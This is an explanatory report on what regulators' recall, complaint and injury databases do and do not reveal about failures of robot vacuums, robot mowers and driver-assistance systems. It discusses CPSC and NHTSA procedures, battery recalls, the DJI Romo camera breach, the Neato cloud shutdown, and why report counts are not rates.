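# What Recall and Complaint Databases Reveal About Failures of Autonomous Consumer Devices

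## How recalls, complaints and crash reports are collected

Autonomous consumer devices are machines that people buy for everyday use and that act, at least partly, on their own. A robot vacuum plans its route around a living room, a robot mower does much the same on a lawn with a spinning blade underneath, and a driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches. Companies have sold these machines in large numbers, and some fail after sale. A battery may catch fire, for example, or a car may brake for no reason. Whether such a failure appears in a public record, and how much people can learn from it, depends on rules that lawmakers wrote mostly for products that don't act on their own, such as toasters and brake pads.

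Two US agencies run most of the system. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household products, including robot vacuums and mowers, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers road vehicles. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* refers complaints about off-road motorcycles and go-carts to the CPSC. A complaint is a report that a consumer sends to a regulator or manufacturer, and it is usually unverified. A recall is a formal action, recorded by a regulator, to repair, replace or refund a product with a safety defect. A recall for a software defect may consist only of a download.

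Suppose a supplier makes a distance sensor with a weak solder joint. After about a year of vibration the joint cracks, and the sensor then signals a clear path even when something is in front of it. One manufacturer has built the sensor into a robot mower, and another has built it into a car with driver assistance. On Monday, March 2, 2026, the mower runs into its owner's foot. The same day, in another town, the car does not slow for a parked van, and its driver brakes just in time. Both owners complain.

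### The mower: from complaint to recall

The mower's owner files a report on SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public complaint site. According to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency has up to five business days, "where practicable", to check that the report contains the minimum information required by law and send it to the manufacturer, which in this case means by March 9. The report appears on the site ten business days later, on March 23, along with the manufacturer's comment if the manufacturer wants one published. Under the site's regulation (CPSC, 2014), the agency publishes on the tenth business day even if it has not yet ruled on a manufacturer's claim that the report is materially inaccurate, and it makes any correction within seven business days of ruling. Staff examine every report, but there are too many to investigate individually.

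Under CPSC guidance, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must also report safety problems themselves. They have 24 hours to do so once they have information about, for example, a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, even if no one has been hurt. A firm that is truly unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes the firm knows what a diligent investigation would have found. If the complaint of March 9 is the mower maker's first sign of trouble, its ten working days end on March 23, the day the complaint goes public, and its report is due on March 24. Failing to report can bring civil or criminal penalties. In 2026 the CPSC announced that the treadmill seller Johnson Health Tech Trading had agreed to pay a civil penalty for failing to report a fall hazard immediately.

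Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, as summarized by Justia, can require a further report from a manufacturer when at least three civil actions concern the same model. The CPSC may share the information it receives under this section only with the manufacturer that sent it and, in some circumstances, with Congress.

The firm's main hazard report is nearly as hard to see. Section 6(b)(5) of the act allows the agency to disclose it only if the agency has filed a legal complaint about the product, reached a settlement that includes a remedy, or published a finding on public health or safety, or if the manufacturer consents. Other parts of section 6 require the CPSC to notify firms before releasing information about them. Congress exempted consumers' reports from that notice requirement when it created the complaint site, as the CPSC explained in its rulemaking. As a result, anyone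 can read the owner's account of the mower within about three weeks, while the manufacturer's account, which may include test results and dozens of similar cases, stays confidential unless a section 6(b)(5) exception applies.

CPSC staff then evaluate the firm's report. Many reports lead to no action because staff conclude that the defect does not create a "substantial product hazard". If they conclude that it does, they work out a corrective action plan with the firm. Firms have a reason to agree under the Fast Track program, because staff make no preliminary finding that a product is hazardous if the firm starts a recall within 20 working days of reporting. Most recalls are agreements of this kind, and both the agency and the firm have accepted the wording of the public notice. The CPSC can also order a recall, but it must first bring a case and give the firm a hearing.

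### When a firm does not cooperate

CPSC can issue a warning when companies do not agree to an acceptable recall. On April 3, 2025, it warned consumers about two INSE cordless stick vacuums, the S6P Pro and the S6T, whose lithium-ion battery packs could overheat and ignite during charging or use (CPSC, 2025). The agency had received 23 reports of the vacuums igniting, melting, smoking or overheating, including at least 10 fires. One importer, Shenzhen Ainuo Home Furnishings, had not agreed to a remedy that the agency considered acceptable, and two manufacturers had not responded to its requests for information or for a recall. These vacuums are not robots, but a robot vacuum with a dangerous battery would fall under the same procedure.

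Without a cooperating firm, the CPSC could do little more, short of litigation, than tell owners to stop using the vacuums and throw them away. Amazon had carried them from May 2020 to January 2025 for about $170. The warning gives owners no refund, repair or replacement, and it has less legal force than a recall. Federal law bans the sale of products under an ordered recall or a voluntary recall undertaken in consultation with the CPSC, but a warning alone does not trigger that ban.

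A count of recalls misses the INSE vacuums and the fires linked to them. A keyword search may wrongly count the vacuums as recalled, because the standard paragraph on battery disposal in the warning about them mentions "this recalled battery".

### Injuries that nobody complains about

If a mower injures its owner and he goes to an emergency room, the injury could reach the CPSC through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), even if he has never heard of SaferProducts.gov. Coders at a sample of hospitals read emergency records and report injuries that involve consumer products. Because the sample is meant to represent the country, the agency can use these cases to estimate national injury totals, which it can't do from complaints.

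The sample covers only about 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments, with none in 14 states (CPSC, 2026). An April 2025 Reuters story, republished by Carrier Management (2025), gives 100 hospitals, but the agency's own later figure is safer to use. The CPSC acknowledges that this design limits its ability to spot rare or fast-emerging hazards, which matters for a new type of robot that few households own. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) also reports tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year. The agency follows up with the injured person or the family in fewer than 1% of cases, so for most injuries nobody asks what the machine did just beforehand.

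A replacement, NEISS-R, is due by early 2027. A contractor, KONZA Health, will automatically filter electronic health records and send the CPSC what it needs, and the agency plans to use AI tools to look for patterns. The CPSC wants 100 hospitals across all 50 states, and Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) reports that the number of records is expected to grow from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million. It is uncertain whether enough hospitals will join. The American Hospital Association and privacy advocates object to how much patient data the contractor would handle. A slide deck for hospitals described participation as mandatory, but the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, has since said it is voluntary. Even if the change goes smoothly, a jump in recorded injuries in 2027 may come from the new method rather than from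 more dangerous products.

NEISS used to cover injuries from car accidents and drug side effects as well as consumer products. In 2025, after job cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it was set to stop collecting data on car accidents and drug side effects, according to Reuters, so it is of little help with driver assistance.

### The CPSC after 2025

The CPSC has five seats and normally needs three members for a quorum. In May 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum*. The law allowed the remaining two to act as a quorum for up to six months, but one of them, Douglas Dziak, resigned on August 22, 2025, leaving Feldman alone. Feldman continued under delegated powers. If a new commissioner joined, he would need that commissioner's agreement to use them, according to Keller and Heckman's *And Then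 There Was One*. The quorum returned on September 8, 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Karen Sessions and Feldman, as reported in CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

The Supreme Court's June 29, 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably matters more in the long run. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal at will. In CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026), Feldman said the ruling should put a swift end to the dismissed commissioners' lawsuit. If he is right, a president can now replace commissioners over policy.

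In October 2026 the CPSC was still a separate agency, despite a plan to abolish it. The 2026 budget request would have moved its work into the Department of Health and Human Services while cutting funding by 10.5% and staff by 14% (Bicycle Retailer, *CPSC proposes reorganization, budget reduction, and staff cuts*, 2025). The move requires a change in the law. In its guidance, the CPSC still tells firms to report within 24 hours and promises them the same confidentiality.

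Accounts conflict on how well the CPSC can act on the reports it receives. Consumer Reports' petition *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), which draws on the organization's own investigation, describes the agency as smaller, slower and less accessible to the public than before. In a CPSC press release issued some days earlier, the agency's inspector general praises the current leadership for better management, though his report still lists resources among the agency's challenges. Both documents are meant to persuade. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the agency requested less money but no further cut from 459 full-time staff. Having fewer staff would not stop owners from filing complaints, but it would reduce the number that anyone follows up, so a fall in recalls after 2025 could as easily result from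 fewer investigators as from safer products.

### Safety Gate in Europe

If the mower is also sold in Germany, it falls under Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous products other than food and medicines. Alerts start with action by a national authority, not with a consumer's complaint. If a German inspector finds the bad sensor and orders the mower off the market, the German authority notifies the European Commission, which passes the alert to the other countries in the system so that they can look for the mower in their own shops. The Commission also publishes alerts on a public website, each identifying the product, the risk and the measure taken.

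Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required manufacturers to notify authorities of dangerous products through an online gateway and to report accidents in which a product caused death or serious harm to health. Consumers can also submit reports, but the public can search only a list of measures taken against products. A product with hundreds of complaints but no official finding against it does not appear on that list, though it would appear on SaferProducts.gov.

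### The car: complaints and early warnings

SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the driver must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system drives under limited conditions, and a human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs no human backup but works only in certain places or conditions, while a Level 5 system would work anywhere a person can drive. Most of what private buyers know as driver assistance is Level 2, and so is the imaginary car. Because the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to be watching, a police officer's report or an owner's complaint may blame the driver for a system failure.

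The owner of the car files a complaint with NHTSA by website or telephone. NHTSA staff review every complaint, and all of them are posted online. The agency asks owners whether they want to share their details with the manufacturer, whereas the CPSC routinely forwards the report. To decide whether to open an investigation, NHTSA staff look for a trend and consider how often the fault seems to occur and how severe the result could be. They use police and media reports as well as complaints, and no fixed number of complaints is required. If the car had hit the van, the manufacturer might also have had to report the crash under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which covers certain crashes involving driving automation.

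NHTSA also collects early-warning reports, a source the CPSC lacks. Companies that make 5,000 or more light vehicles a year must report claims and notices of deaths and injuries every quarter, along with the numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts from dealers and company staff of problems in cars on the road). The schedule in NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* gives companies about two months after a quarter ends. For the first quarter of 2026, the figures were due by June 3 and copies of certain field reports by June 17. If a dealer replaced one of the cracked sensors in early January, NHTSA may therefore have had no record of the repair until June.

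Little of this data reaches the public in a useful form. NHTSA releases death and injury reports, property damage claims and light-vehicle production numbers. NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles* lists data on warranty claims, field reports and owners' complaints to manufacturers as confidential. A sensor that fails without causing a crash would show up first in those categories.

### From investigation to recall

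Suppose that by October 1, 2026, NHTSA has received enough similar complaints to open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The agency sends the manufacturer a letter asking for its data, and older NHTSA training slides give six weeks as the time to answer. The evaluation can end with the case closed, a recall, or an upgrade to an engineering analysis. In this second, deeper stage, the agency may run its own tests, and it can end by requesting a recall. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. If it meets both goals and starts the second stage as soon as the first ends, the investigation of the sensor will end by December 1, 2028, two years and nine months after the driver braked for the van.

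These are goals, not legal deadlines, and NHTSA has a poor record of meeting them. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, found that the agency had missed its time goals for all five types of investigation examined. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 investigations ran late, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. That sample is old, and NHTSA has restructured its defects office. It has also changed its goals. Older slides list four and twelve months, so an investigation that is on time today could have been late under the earlier goals.

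The legal deadlines begin only once somebody decides that a safety defect exists. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the manufacturer must then file a report within five working days. If a car maker reaches its decision on Friday, December 1, 2028, the report is due on December 8. The report must state how many vehicles may have the defect and what percentage are likely to have it, though the company can supply missing details later. It must also give a chronology of the main events behind the decision, including warranty claims, field reports and the dates they were received. This chronology is often the best public evidence of how a fault came to light, and much of its content would otherwise never become public. If a supplier sold a defective sensor to several car makers, the supplier and each car maker would have to file.

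The manufacturer must send owners a letter within 60 days of the report, here by February 6, 2029, although a working remedy may take longer. It then reports on its progress for eight consecutive quarters and once a year for three more years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §30118*. A vehicle recall never expires, so someone who buys the car second-hand in 2035 can still claim the repair.

If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can move toward an order. Under the U.S. Code, it must notify the company immediately after making an initial decision that a defect exists. Under the regulation published on FindLaw, the letter must make available all the information behind the decision, and the company has a right to contest it in writing or at a public meeting. Few cases get that far. Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* notes that manufacturers' recalls are mostly labeled "voluntary", though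 many follow an NHTSA investigation into complaints. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label whether a company found the fault itself or agreed to a recall only after prolonged questioning by the agency.

### Why a count is not a rate

The INSE warning gives 23 reports but no sales figure. That is about one report per 435 vacuums if buyers own 10,000 of them, or one per 43,000 if they own a million. Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much a product is in use, whether in units, miles or hours. Without it, comparing the incident counts of two products does not show which is more dangerous.

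The choice of unit matters as well. Here are two invented robot mowers over one year.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of injury | 40 | 10 |
| Mowers in use | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 mowers | 2 | 20 |
| Hours of use per mower | 50 | 500 |
| Reports per million hours | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Model A looks four times worse by raw count, and Model B looks ten times worse per machine, but the two are about equal per hour of mowing.

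Even the last row is a fair comparison only if owners report the same share of injuries for both mowers, and there is no reason to expect that they do. Real incidents go unreported because an owner has to notice the failure, blame the machine rather than himself, know that a complaint site exists, and use it. Suppose that owners of Model A report one injury in ten and owners of Model B, who perhaps paid more or read about the fault in the news, report one in two. The true figures are then 400 injuries and 20, or 4 per million hours against 0.8, so Model A is five times as dangerous, but the database would look the same whether or not the reporting rates differed.

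Vehicle records have better exposure data than most, because NHTSA publishes light-vehicle production numbers and every recall report includes the number of vehicles it covers. However, these figures do not show how many miles people drove with the assistance system on, which is the exposure that matters for a fault that appears only when the system is steering.

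## Robot vacuums: battery recalls and a camera breach

The formal US recalls of robot vacuums concern machines that clean swimming pools rather than floors. These robots run underwater on battery power and charge on land. Three CPSC recalls covered them between August 2023 and April 2026, all because a battery or charger could overheat.

### Pool robots that overheat

Justia's *Recalls*, a list of CPSC notices about vacuum cleaners, dates the recall of Aiper's Elite Pro robots to August 24, 2023. Aiper, a Chinese company, had sold about 22,000 of them in the United States. If an owner plugged in the charging cord without its adapter, the battery could overheat and short-circuit. According to the CPSC, Aiper had received 17 reports of overheating, including one of a minor burn to a fingertip, and no reports of property damage.

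Aiper offered Elite Pro owners its larger Seagull Pro as a free replacement, then recalled that model too nineteen months later. This time the charging adapter itself could overheat, according to CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025). Aiper had 19 reports of Seagull Pros melting, smoking or catching fire while charging, five of them with property damage. The recall covered about 32,660 robots in the United States and 2,530 in Canada. An owner who followed the 2023 recall instructions may therefore have swapped one fire hazard for another, then had to exchange the second robot for a third model, the Scuba S1.

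The 2025 notice does not separate replacement robots from purchased ones, so the number of owners affected by both recalls is unknown. It also omits the dates of individual reports, so the public cannot tell whether Aiper already had complaints about the Seagull Pro when it chose that model as the remedy, about five months after it went on sale. The 2025 recall went through the Fast Track program, and the notice does not give the cause of the adapter's overheating.

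Wybotics, another Chinese manufacturer, recalled about 5,000 robotic pool vacuums from its S1 and Osprey 700 Max lines on April 9, 2026. The company had received ten reports of overheating or fire, nine with property damage and none with injuries, according to CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026). Some of these robots were not charging at the time, so staying nearby during charging, which could have lowered the risk with a Seagull Pro, would not have been enough. Wybotics had stopped selling the models by the end of November 2024, more than 16 months before the recall.

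Dividing reports by units gives these figures for the three recalls:

| | Aiper Elite Pro | Aiper Seagull Pro | Wybotics S1 and Osprey 700 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall date | August 2023 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
| US units (about) | 22,000 | 32,660 | 5,000 |
| Reports | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| Reports per 10,000 units | 7.7 | 5.8 | 20 |
| Reports of property damage | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Property damage per 10,000 units | 0 | 1.5 | 18 |

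These counts of reports per robot are not failure rates, partly because owners had the Wybotics robots for longer than the Seagull Pro. If sales were steady over the months when each product was on the market, the average Wybotics robot was about 26 months old at its recall and the average Seagull Pro about 17 months old. Adjusting for age gives roughly 9 reports per 10,000 robots per year for Wybotics and 4 for the Seagull Pro, which reduces the gap from a factor of 3.4 to about 2.2. This comparison still assumes that owners used both products equally often, and nobody publishes how many hours a pool robot runs or charges.

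Chance also matters with counts this small. Ten reports are consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18, and 19 reports with an average of about 11 to 30. The ranges for the two products overlap after adjusting for the age of the robots.

The reports also differ in severity. Elite Pro owners reported overheating, while even the mildest reports about the Wybotics Seagull Pro involved melting and smoking. Nine of the ten Wybotics reports involved property damage, and none of the Elite Pro reports did. The Wybotics battery may fail more violently, or its owners may have contacted the company only after something had burned. In the second case, the company never heard about many milder failures, and the real rate is higher than 20 per 10,000.

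Dividing reports by the number of recalled units can also overstate the rate for a whole model. Wybotics recalled only robots with certain serial numbers, presumably from the batches in which the problem had appeared. Dividing the ten reports by the number of S1 and Osprey 700 Max robots ever sold would give a lower rate.

The count also depends on which countries it covers. Health Canada had recorded one Seagull Pro fire in Canada as of March 27, 2025, and the US notice does not make clear whether its 19 reports include that fire. The difference can be large. For a 2026 recall of Rowenta cordless vacuums, which are not robots, CPSC's *Vacuum Cleaners* page lists two reports from the US and 65 from other countries.

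Regulators outside the United States have recorded a fault more specific to pool robots. In Britain, the government notice *Product Recall* (2025) reports that water could get into the battery enclosure of the Zodiac Freerider RF 5200 iQ and cause a short circuit or thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which a hot lithium battery keeps heating itself until it burns. Product Safety Australia (2024) describes much the same hazard in a cordless pool robot and attributes it to a manufacturing defect that left weak points in the enclosure.

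### Floor robots and the eufy batteries

Neither Justia's list of vacuum recalls nor the CPSC's category page shows a CPSC recall of a robot floor vacuum. Justia's list covers ten recalls from April 2015 to March 2025, and the only robots on it are the two Aiper models. The rest are upright, handheld, wet-dry and other conventional vacuums with a risk of fire or electric shock. The newest entry on the CPSC page, from July 2, 2026, is the Rowenta recall. A recall that the agency filed under batteries or chargers might not appear in either place, so a robot floor vacuum recall may have been missed.

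The battery fires have nothing to do with self-steering, since conventional cordless vacuums have the same problem, sometimes on a larger scale. CPSC's *BISSELL Recalls Multi Reach Hand and Floor Vacuum Cleaners* (2024) covers about 142,000 vacuums whose battery packs could overheat and smoke, more than twice the number of pool robots in the three recalls combined.

Anker, the Chinese electronics company behind the eufy brand, found a battery fault in its robot vacuums through its own quality control. It traced the fault to a single production batch of lithium-ion packs, code 22D51, made during the week of December 19, 2022, and estimated that 0.07% of the packs in the batch might smoke, melt or ignite. The packs could be in nine eufy robot vacuum models or two kinds of replacement battery. Anker asked anyone who had bought one of these products between April 1 and August 10, 2023 to check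 the serial number. It told owners with an affected pack to stop using it at once and said it would send a new one.

Unlike the figures in the table, Anker's 0.07% is an estimate of how many packs had the defect. Aiper's 17 reports for 22,000 Elite Pro units give a similar rate, 0.077%, but count only owners who got in touch. Anker's estimate can include packs whose owners never noticed or reported smoke, but it relies on testing whose method the company does not describe. The notice also gives no batch size, so readers can't calculate how many packs were dangerous.

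The same batteries were formally recalled in Canada. Anker had sold at most 240 of the affected products there and had received no reports of incidents as of October 13, 2023, according to Health Canada's *Battery Pack Within Certain eufy RoboVac X8 Hybrid Vacuums*. If 0.07% of those were defective, the expected number of defective packs in Canada was about 0.17, so the lack of incidents is unsurprising and does not show whether the hazard was real. Canadian complaints would almost certainly never have revealed this fault.

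Owners in both the United States and Canada could get a new battery, but in the United States the eufy programme does not appear in Justia's list of vacuum recalls. Canadian law prohibits anyone from selling a recalled product or giving it away. The US ban on selling recalled products would not cover products in a replacement programme that a company runs by itself, and someone who buys a used eufy robot might never receive the email.

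### The DJI Romo breach

In February 2026 news outlets reported a failure in which the robots worked normally and nobody was hurt. The robot was the Romo, the first robot vacuum from DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones. The Romo has a camera and a microphone, and its owner controls it with a phone app that communicates with the robot through DJI's servers.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his DJI Romo with a PlayStation 5 controller for fun. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant from Anthropic, to reverse-engineer the messages that DJI's app and servers exchanged, and then wrote his own app. He also extracted his robot's security token, which a device or app presents to a server to prove its identity. His app used the token to connect to DJI's servers.

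The servers then sent Azdoufal data from other people's robots. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries, while TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reports more than 6,700. He could watch live video, listen through the microphones and put together floor plans of strangers' homes. The servers also exposed the robots' IP addresses, which an intruder could have used to estimate where the homes were, according to DroneDJ (2026).

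A missing permission check caused the breach. DJI's system used MQTT, a common messaging protocol for connected devices. Each device publishes its messages under labels called topics, and a central server, the broker, passes them on to every client subscribed to those topics. A secure broker checks both that a client's token is genuine and that the client may read the topic. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI's broker did not make the second check, so any client with a valid token could subscribe to a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics, and receive messages from other owners' robots.

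TechRadar attributes the breach to the server storing device data in plain text, although the encryption of messages in transit worked. This is compatible with the other explanation, because encryption between a home and a server keeps out eavesdroppers on the connection but can't protect the owner if the server then delivers the readable message to the wrong customer.

Azdoufal did not exploit the access. He took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Keller reports on the Swiss retail site Digitec that DJI responded within 24 hours and that the gap has been closed since February 11.

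In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI dates the discovery earlier, saying that a routine internal review in late January found a "backend validation issue" that also affected some of its portable power stations. Two independent researchers then reported the same flaw through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security holes. DJI says that its updates fully resolved the issue without any action from owners, and that it found no evidence of misuse.

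According to Keller, The Verge objected to DJI's first statement, which said the company had found the flaw in January and patched it in early February. Azdoufal showed journalists a working breach after that patch, so it could not have been enough. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on the site of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, describes an automatic two-stage fix that began on February 8, which fits The Verge's version. DJI quite possibly found the flaw in January and repaired only part of it. The only source for the January date is DJI itself, since an internal review leaves no public record.

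Some problems remained after the main repair. TechRadar mentions a way to stream video from a Romo without its security PIN and another flaw too serious to describe in public. DJI said it had resolved "the issue," referring to the server flaw, but did not mention the PIN.

DJI's statement also lists three security certifications the Romo holds, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer products. It does not give their dates. If the Romo already had them in January, the certifying bodies missed a security flaw that a customer found while trying to connect a game controller.

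The US recall system would not have caught the Romo camera breach or recorded it afterwards. The CPSC describes its job as protecting the public from an unreasonable risk of injury, and a stranger watching someone's living room does not injure anyone in that sense. The 24-hour reporting duty also concerns safety hazards, so DJI probably had nothing to report to the agency. The complaint site would not have helped either, because owners complain about what they notice, and a Romo sending video to a stranger would have kept cleaning the floor as usual.

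A recall also requires a defective product in somebody's home. Here the defect was on DJI's servers, and the company could repair it without touching the robots. Carmakers must give NHTSA a chronology even when the fix is a download, but DJI had no similar duty to the CPSC. DJI's published account does not say when the vulnerability began, and the finding that nobody misused the data comes from the company's own investigation.

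On July 28, 2026, the FCC, which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of products that it considers a threat to national security (FCC, 2026). The agency's fact sheet gives humanoid and four-legged robots as examples, but the definition covers any mobile robot that weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including its docking station, and can navigate, avoid obstacles and be operated remotely. According to Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*, this includes robot vacuums and robot mowers. Companies can't sell new foreign-made models without special approval, but stores may keep selling models that the FCC has already authorized.

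The ban is unlikely to prevent another case like the Romo. Justin Stewart, who works on digital privacy and security at Consumer Reports, points out that a company seeking an exemption must describe its ownership, supply chain and plans for US manufacturing, but is not asked about encryption or authentication. An American-made robot would be just as exposed if its server lacked the same check. The order could leave some owners worse off, because existing robots are guaranteed permission to receive security updates only until January 1, 2029. After that date, unless the government extends the deadline, a company might find a security flaw in an older robot and be unable to patch it.

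### Neato robots after the cloud shutdown

Unlike Romo owners, who had no way to notice what had gone wrong, owners of Neato robot vacuums noticed at once when their robots lost cloud service. The German group Vorwerk closed Neato Robotics, its American subsidiary, in 2023. The robots' cloud services were supposed to run for another five years, but two years later Neato announced that it was switching them off. The robots could then be started only by hand, according to heise online's *Vorwerk subsidiary Neato shuts down cloud server, hoovers lose functions*.

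Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, has published complaints from owners about the end of Neato's cloud services. M. F. (2026), in *Reclamo cessazione servizi cloud*, had bought a Botvac D7 Connected for its permanent home map, room selection, and app control and scheduling, all of which depended on the cloud. The company replied that the robots still worked in manual mode. S. L. (2026), in *Dismissione App Neato Robotics*, rejected that answer for the newer D10, arguing that manual mode changed the nature of a product Neato had sold as a smart, connected appliance. A petition to keep the cloud running, openPetition's *Vorwerk need to stop destroying working hardware! Keep Neato Robotics cloud alive!* (2025), collected 5,456 signatures.

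These complaints led a consumer protection authority to act, under a different law from the one that governs recalls and without anyone having to show that a robot was dangerous. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) received several complaints between November 2025 and April 2026. On April 22 its officials inspected the offices of two Vorwerk companies with help from the financial police, and the next day it announced an investigation into a possible misleading and aggressive commercial practice. It reasoned that switching off the software of an otherwise fully working device radically changes the product's nature, features and value.

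Vorwerk had meanwhile made its own offer to European customers who had bought a Neato robot since May 2023 and actively used its cloud features. They could exchange it for a new Kobold VR7, according to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*. The offer excluded everyone who had bought a robot before Vorwerk announced Neato's closure, which must have been most owners.

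On November 19, 2026, the Italian Competition Authority closed the case by accepting broader, binding commitments from the Vorwerk companies. The cut-off purchase date moved back to October 1, 2020. Owners of a D8, D9 or D10 can exchange it for a VR7, while owners of the older D4, D6 and D7 get a €500 voucher for Vorwerk products. S. L. can therefore claim a new robot if the purchase date qualifies, and M. F. can claim a voucher. The scheme covers all of Europe. Vorwerk must also extend its warranty on the VR7's digital services, including security updates, to ten years.

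The Neato investigation led to a binding remedy seven months after it opened, which is quicker than NHTSA's eight-month target for the preliminary stage alone of a vehicle investigation. The Neato case was easier to establish because all the owners lost the same functions at around the same time, Neato had announced the shutdown itself, and investigators did not need to test any robots.

Neato's vacuums are not the only ones that depend on a manufacturer's servers. TechRadar describes an engineer who discovered that his iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending logs to its manufacturer. After he blocked the logs, the company disabled the robot remotely. He later got it working again without the cloud. Neither case would count as a safety defect, so neither would appear in a recall database, but the OECD's monitor of AI incidents does include the Neato shutdown.

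### Navigation and entanglement

The public record holds very little on navigation problems in robot vacuums, even though the machines steer themselves around people, pets, cables and stairs. None of the ten recalls on Justia's list involves navigation, or hair, clothing or cords caught in a brush. The pool-robot recalls and the eufy notice are about batteries and chargers, and the Neato owners complained about functions that had disappeared.

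The near absence of complaints could mean that the robots navigate safely, or that people don't report the trouble they have. A robot vacuum is slow, light and low to the ground, so its failures are usually just a nuisance. An owner whose robot damages a phone cable or gets stuck under the sofa will probably contact the manufacturer, return the robot or put up with it. The company keeps any complaint in its own files, because the CPSC collects no early-warning reports. Serious injuries could still reach the agency through its emergency-room sample, though that can easily miss rare ones.

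The closest thing to a navigation recall is that of iRobot's Clean Base, a dock that empties the Roomba i7+'s dustbin when the robot returns to charge. The Roomba is meant for dry floors only. According to Health Canada's *iRobot Clean Base for Roomba® i7+ Robot Vacuum recalled* (2020), if the robot takes in a significant amount of liquid, the suction motor can spread it onto the dock's circuit board and short it out. A person vacuuming would normally see a puddle and stop, but a robot cleaning while its owner is at work can drive through a spilled drink or a pet's accident and carry the liquid back to the plugged-in dock.

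Canada recalled 11,971 docks in December 2020, with no reported incidents. Owners received a power cord with a fuse or, in some cases, a new dock. The fuse limits the damage once liquid has reached the circuit board, but it doesn't stop the robot from driving through a puddle. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Roomba Warns of Short-Circuit Risks* puts the wider total at as many as 220,000 docks. iRobot told the US press that it was contacting customers directly, according to Fox Business' *Roomba maker iRobot issues potential malfunction warning about certain docking stations*. Justia's list of vacuum recalls has no entry for the dock.

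## Robot mowers: blade, battery and charging faults

Robot mowers can do more harm than robot vacuums because they have a spinning blade. Three CPSC recalls between 2008 and 2023 covered robot mowers or their docking stations. The first was about the blade, and the other two were about fire.

### The LawnBott recall

In April 2008 the importer Kyodo America recalled about 530 LawnBott mowers, made in Italy by Zucchetti Centro Sistemi. The mowers drove themselves and found the edge of the lawn by detecting a signal from a perimeter cable. According to CPSC (2008), the blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a gap at the side was large enough for a foot to get past the shield and reach them. Kyodo America knew of one injury, to an owner who suffered minor cuts after lifting the mower.

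Nobody had reported a foot injury, so someone probably found the gap by examining the mower, perhaps after the report about lifting. The notice does not include details of how the gap was found.

The CPSC told owners to stop using the mowers immediately, but the repair would not be ready until the end of June. Owners who had paid $1,750 to $2,750 were supposed to leave their mowers idle for two months of the growing season, and some probably kept using them.

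### Husqvarna: a charging pattern that wore out batteries

Husqvarna recalled about 1,400 all-wheel-drive Automowers in February 2022 because their lithium-ion batteries could overheat. The company had received five reports of overheating, including two fires, and none of injuries, according to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard (Recall Alert)* (2022).

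This fault had more to do with the machine's autonomy than the battery faults in pool robots did. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards blamed the charging pattern, which stressed the batteries and degraded them more than usual. A robot mower returns to its dock and charges on its own, so its software largely determines the strain on the battery.

Husqvarna's remedy fits this explanation. The company sent the mowers a software update and gave a new battery to owners whose mowers had gone through more than 1,200 charging cycles. Dealers began selling these models in March 2020, less than two years before the recall. To pass 1,200 cycles in that time, even one of the first mowers sold would have had to charge about 1.7 times a day on average, winters included, which is more often than most people charge a cordless vacuum.

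The offer also implies that the mowers counted their charging cycles. This count measures exposure better than any data available for pool robots, because the company could use it to calculate the number of fires per charge. Neither regulator published such a figure.

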